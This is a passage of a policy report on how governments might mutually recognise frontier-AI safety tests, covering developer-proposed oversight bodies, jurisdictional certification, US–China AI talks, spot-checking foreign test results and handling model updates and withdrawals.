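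"Recognition" in that text applies to security practices, which might include how a company protects a model's weights. It does not commit either country to accept the other's test results. Canada also could not accept a British approval of a model, because AISI does not issue approvals. The partnership is useful groundwork for reliance, and the two countries could share classified findings through the Five Eyes channel that they could not share through the wider network.

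### Ten regimes and 45 agreements

Mutual recognition requires an agreement between every pair of governments that want to accept each other's results. With *n* governments there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the network's ten members would need 45 agreements, and an eleventh member would have to negotiate ten more. Under a shared scheme, all members would sign the same text, including any that joined later.

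Forty-five agreements may be more than the members need, because American companies build nearly all the most capable models. Nine agreements with Washington would cover most of what the other members want to know, but all nine would depend on the US government's willingness to share. Granados Hernández's idea of relying on one respected reviewer in London would also need only nine agreements, but London would have to keep its access to American models.

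Governments could agree to accept each other's test results and still set their own limits. If they went much further and accepted each other's decisions, a developer free to choose where to apply would pick the most lenient reviewer, and every other country would have to accept the outcome. Aviation authorities avoid this by starting with a review by the manufacturer's home authority, which for frontier AI would usually be American.

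However, the United States would have to start issuing approvals before foreign governments could recognise them. Executive Order 14409 does not provide for a certificate at the end of the government's 30-day review.

### Three plans from American developers

In 2026, the heads of three American AI developers proposed ways to fill that gap. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to the South African news site TechCentral, AI companies would fund the body, and most of its board would be independent technical experts. It would test models for cyber and biological dangers, deception and risks from agents. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests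 proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Foreign regulators would welcome the body's plan to test models against a published protocol, because they could read the test and decide whether they trusted it. They would be less happy that the companies under review would fund the body, that it would answer to the US government, and that the plan reserves no seats for other countries. TechCentral points out that African governments would have no voice in a body that could decide which models reach them.

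Google has since described another version in a policy paper, which *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Developers would certify their own models to a Federal AI Regulation Organization before releasing anything significantly more capable. Audit firms would visit once a year and initially check whether a company had followed its own process. Foreign regulators would probably trust this version less, because they would be accepting the developer's word, backed by an audit of its procedures.

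Hassabis wants his rules to cover every frontier model, whatever its country of origin. Once the tests became mandatory, a Chinese company selling a hosted service to Americans would have to pass them or leave the American market. But DeepSeek and Zhipu can publish open-weight models without entering that market, and the US government could not recall the copies.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency like the FAA, with the legal power to block unsafe models. Pielemeier and colleagues consider Anthropic's proposals the most detailed on the independence of assessors. The agency could assign assessors to companies at random, so that developers could not choose a friendly one. Foreign regulators could also see that the agency's approval meant something, because it had the power to refuse. They would still have to accept an American judgement about which risks matter.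 The United States also has less to gain from the arrangement than in aviation, where it needs Europe to accept Boeing aircraft.

A federal agency would have no more power over Chinese developers abroad than Hassabis's body would. To address this, Anthropic has suggested a global standards body that could slow the release of models, and a treaty with China on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It compares the treaty to SALT, the American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons. The two sides in SALT could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing, so an AI treaty would need inspectors or some other way to check compliance.

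Sam Altman of OpenAI called in July for an international forum led by the United States. Other governments would at least take part, but the forum's verdicts would bind them only if they agreed to that. American leadership would also make it harder for China to join. OpenAI wants CAISI to become the US government's main testing body but has not taken a position on whether it should be able to stop a release. Allied governments already know CAISI from the network and might accept its unclassified results as evidence, which would amount to reliance.

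Meta rejects the premise of all three plans. Mark Zuckerberg has argued that delaying a release "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead, and would rather give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Such a review could finish before training ends, but only a developer's home government is likely to get such access, which would leave foreign regulators with nothing to examine until launch.

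Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects to company-led schemes for a different reason. "Voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard," he said. He noted that the Basel committee on banking and the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, worked because countries that ignored them faced consequences.

### Certifying countries instead of models

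Trager and colleagues applied that lesson to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would judge governments and leave individual models to them. The plan, which they call jurisdictional certification, has three steps:

1. The organisation and its members agree on minimum standards for how a government should oversee AI developers.
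2. The organisation examines each country's rules and enforcement, and certifies the countries that meet the standards.
3. Certified countries refuse products that depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs.

The developer's home government would still decide whether a model was safe, and other members would accept the model because they trusted that government's review system. Similarly, the FAA limits foreign airlines' flights to the United States if their home authority falls below international standards. This arrangement would address the problems of duplicate and sequential reviews, because a model from a certified country would not need ten more safety reviews. It would not remove conflicts over political content or privacy unless the members included those subjects in the standard.

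This proposal also gives the clearest answer to how Chinese developers would be regulated. Chinese law would bind them, and Beijing would have a commercial reason to make that law strict enough, because Chinese companies would otherwise lose customers in every member country. The threat to withhold chips would be weaker against China, because the United States already restricts its supply.

The United States is the harder case because its review is voluntary, so a standard that required compulsory oversight would exclude it. The other members would then have to either lower the standard or ban products that used most of the world's best models, including their own companies' products. A market-access penalty works on countries that depend on the members more than the members depend on them. For frontier AI, that includes almost every country except the United States, where most of the developers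 are.

Customs officers would also struggle to enforce the import rule. They can have an uncertified chatbot service blocked, but they cannot tell by looking at a car whether its engineers used an uncertified model to design the brakes.

### The US–China dialogue

A global certifier or Anthropic's treaty would achieve little without both the United States and China. The two governments talked about AI several times in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models. He also described the aim as putting "US best practices, US values" into AI and spreading them to the world, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Chinese officials would have taken that to mean they were being asked to adopt American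 rules.

China and the United States held their first formal dialogue on AI in September, in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. On 25 September the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would have a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese versions of the announcement side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI".

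Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. No US federal law yet requires such reports, so for now Washington can warn Beijing only about incidents it learns of in other ways.

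On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would put them at the first stage of compatibility, which is sharing methods. He did not suggest that either country would accept the other's results.

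Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, so his administration seems very unlikely to hand decisions to an international certifier.

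United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. Neither government had published an outcome by early December. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

### Secret tests and political distrust

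Distrust between allies is milder, but it can still cause a recognition agreement to fail. A host government has to believe that the home government ran the tests properly and reported them honestly, even when the model belongs to one of the home country's most valuable companies.

The host government could check the home government's results by repeating a random sample of its tests. Suppose the home government reports 50 tests, of which five are wrong, and the host repeats ten at random. The host has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five while doing only a fifth of the work, and a home government that expects such checks has a good reason to be careful. The calculation assumes that repeating a faulty test always exposes the fault, which would require the same version of the model and the same access.

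Random checks do not work with a classified benchmark, because the host cannot repeat a test it has never seen. The two governments could instead compare results on older models. If AISI had already measured the hacking skills of ten public models, the US government could run its secret benchmark on the same ten and share only the scores. If both sets of results ranked the models in roughly the same order, AISI would have some reason to believe the American result for an eleventh. This would reveal little about the tasks, but it would not show whether the American threshold was set at the right level.

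Unequal access is harder to work around. A recognition agreement between Britain and the EU would be of little use for a new American model if only one of them had received it. Governments could agree to require developers to give all reviewers in a scheme the same version on the same day. That would prevent the US government from asking for a long head start, but it would probably want at least a few days to repair its own systems before other reviewers received the model.

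Countries with different values can limit mutual recognition of tests to the hazards they agree on. China and Western governments would not accept each other's judgements of what a chatbot may write about Chinese politics, but they could still accept each other's cyber tests. A developer would still need a separate version of its model for China, but it would not have to repeat every test of the model's hacking skills.

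### New versions after approval

Developers update models far more often than drug companies change a medicine. Anthropic brought back Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new classifier, so a certificate for the 9 June version would have been out of date. A developer that made six significant updates a year would have to send 60 notices in total if it reported to ten separate regimes, or six if it reported to a shared scheme.

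The governments would have to agree on what counts as a significant change to a model. A stricter filter probably does not need a full review, although it may need a quick check that it has not broken anything else. More training or access to new tools, however, can add dangerous abilities. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices get planned changes approved in advance, and AI regulators could do the same for routine safeguards. Similarly, Hassabis's plan would handle flaws found after release through a managed patching process.

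Recognition agreements also have to cover withdrawals. If ten countries automatically followed the home government's decision to suspend a model, one mistaken order could remove it everywhere, much as the June shutdown did. If none of them followed, a developer could keep selling a model abroad after its own government had found a serious danger. A sensible compromise would be for the first government to share its evidence at once and for the others to decide within a few days. In June, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, so the other governments might have had little evidence to assess.

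### Reviews worth keeping separate

Governments that work together more closely are more likely to miss the same things. If four reviewers all used the same tasks and shared one set of results, they would catch little more than one reviewer would. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore allowed the two institutions to interpret the same evaluation separately when the method is uncertain.

Governments could run some tests jointly and others separately. Suppose four governments spend the first 20 days of a 30-day window on one joint set of tests, and then each spends the last ten days looking for problems in its own way. The developer waits 30 days. The reviews take 60 days of testing in total, half of what four separate 30-day reviews would take, and each government still has its own chance to find flaws that the joint tests missed.

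Simulated cyberattacks suit joint testing because testers can score them in the same way. Loss of human control is better studied separately, since experts disagree about how to measure it and a single agreed method might be wrong. Governments would also want to examine risks to their own hospitals, elections or power grids, because foreign testers would know less about them.

Small countries could contribute to this without building another AISI. Kenya is unlikely to match Britain's cyber tests, but Kenyan testers are better placed to check whether a model's safeguards still work when someone asks in Swahili for help with a crime.
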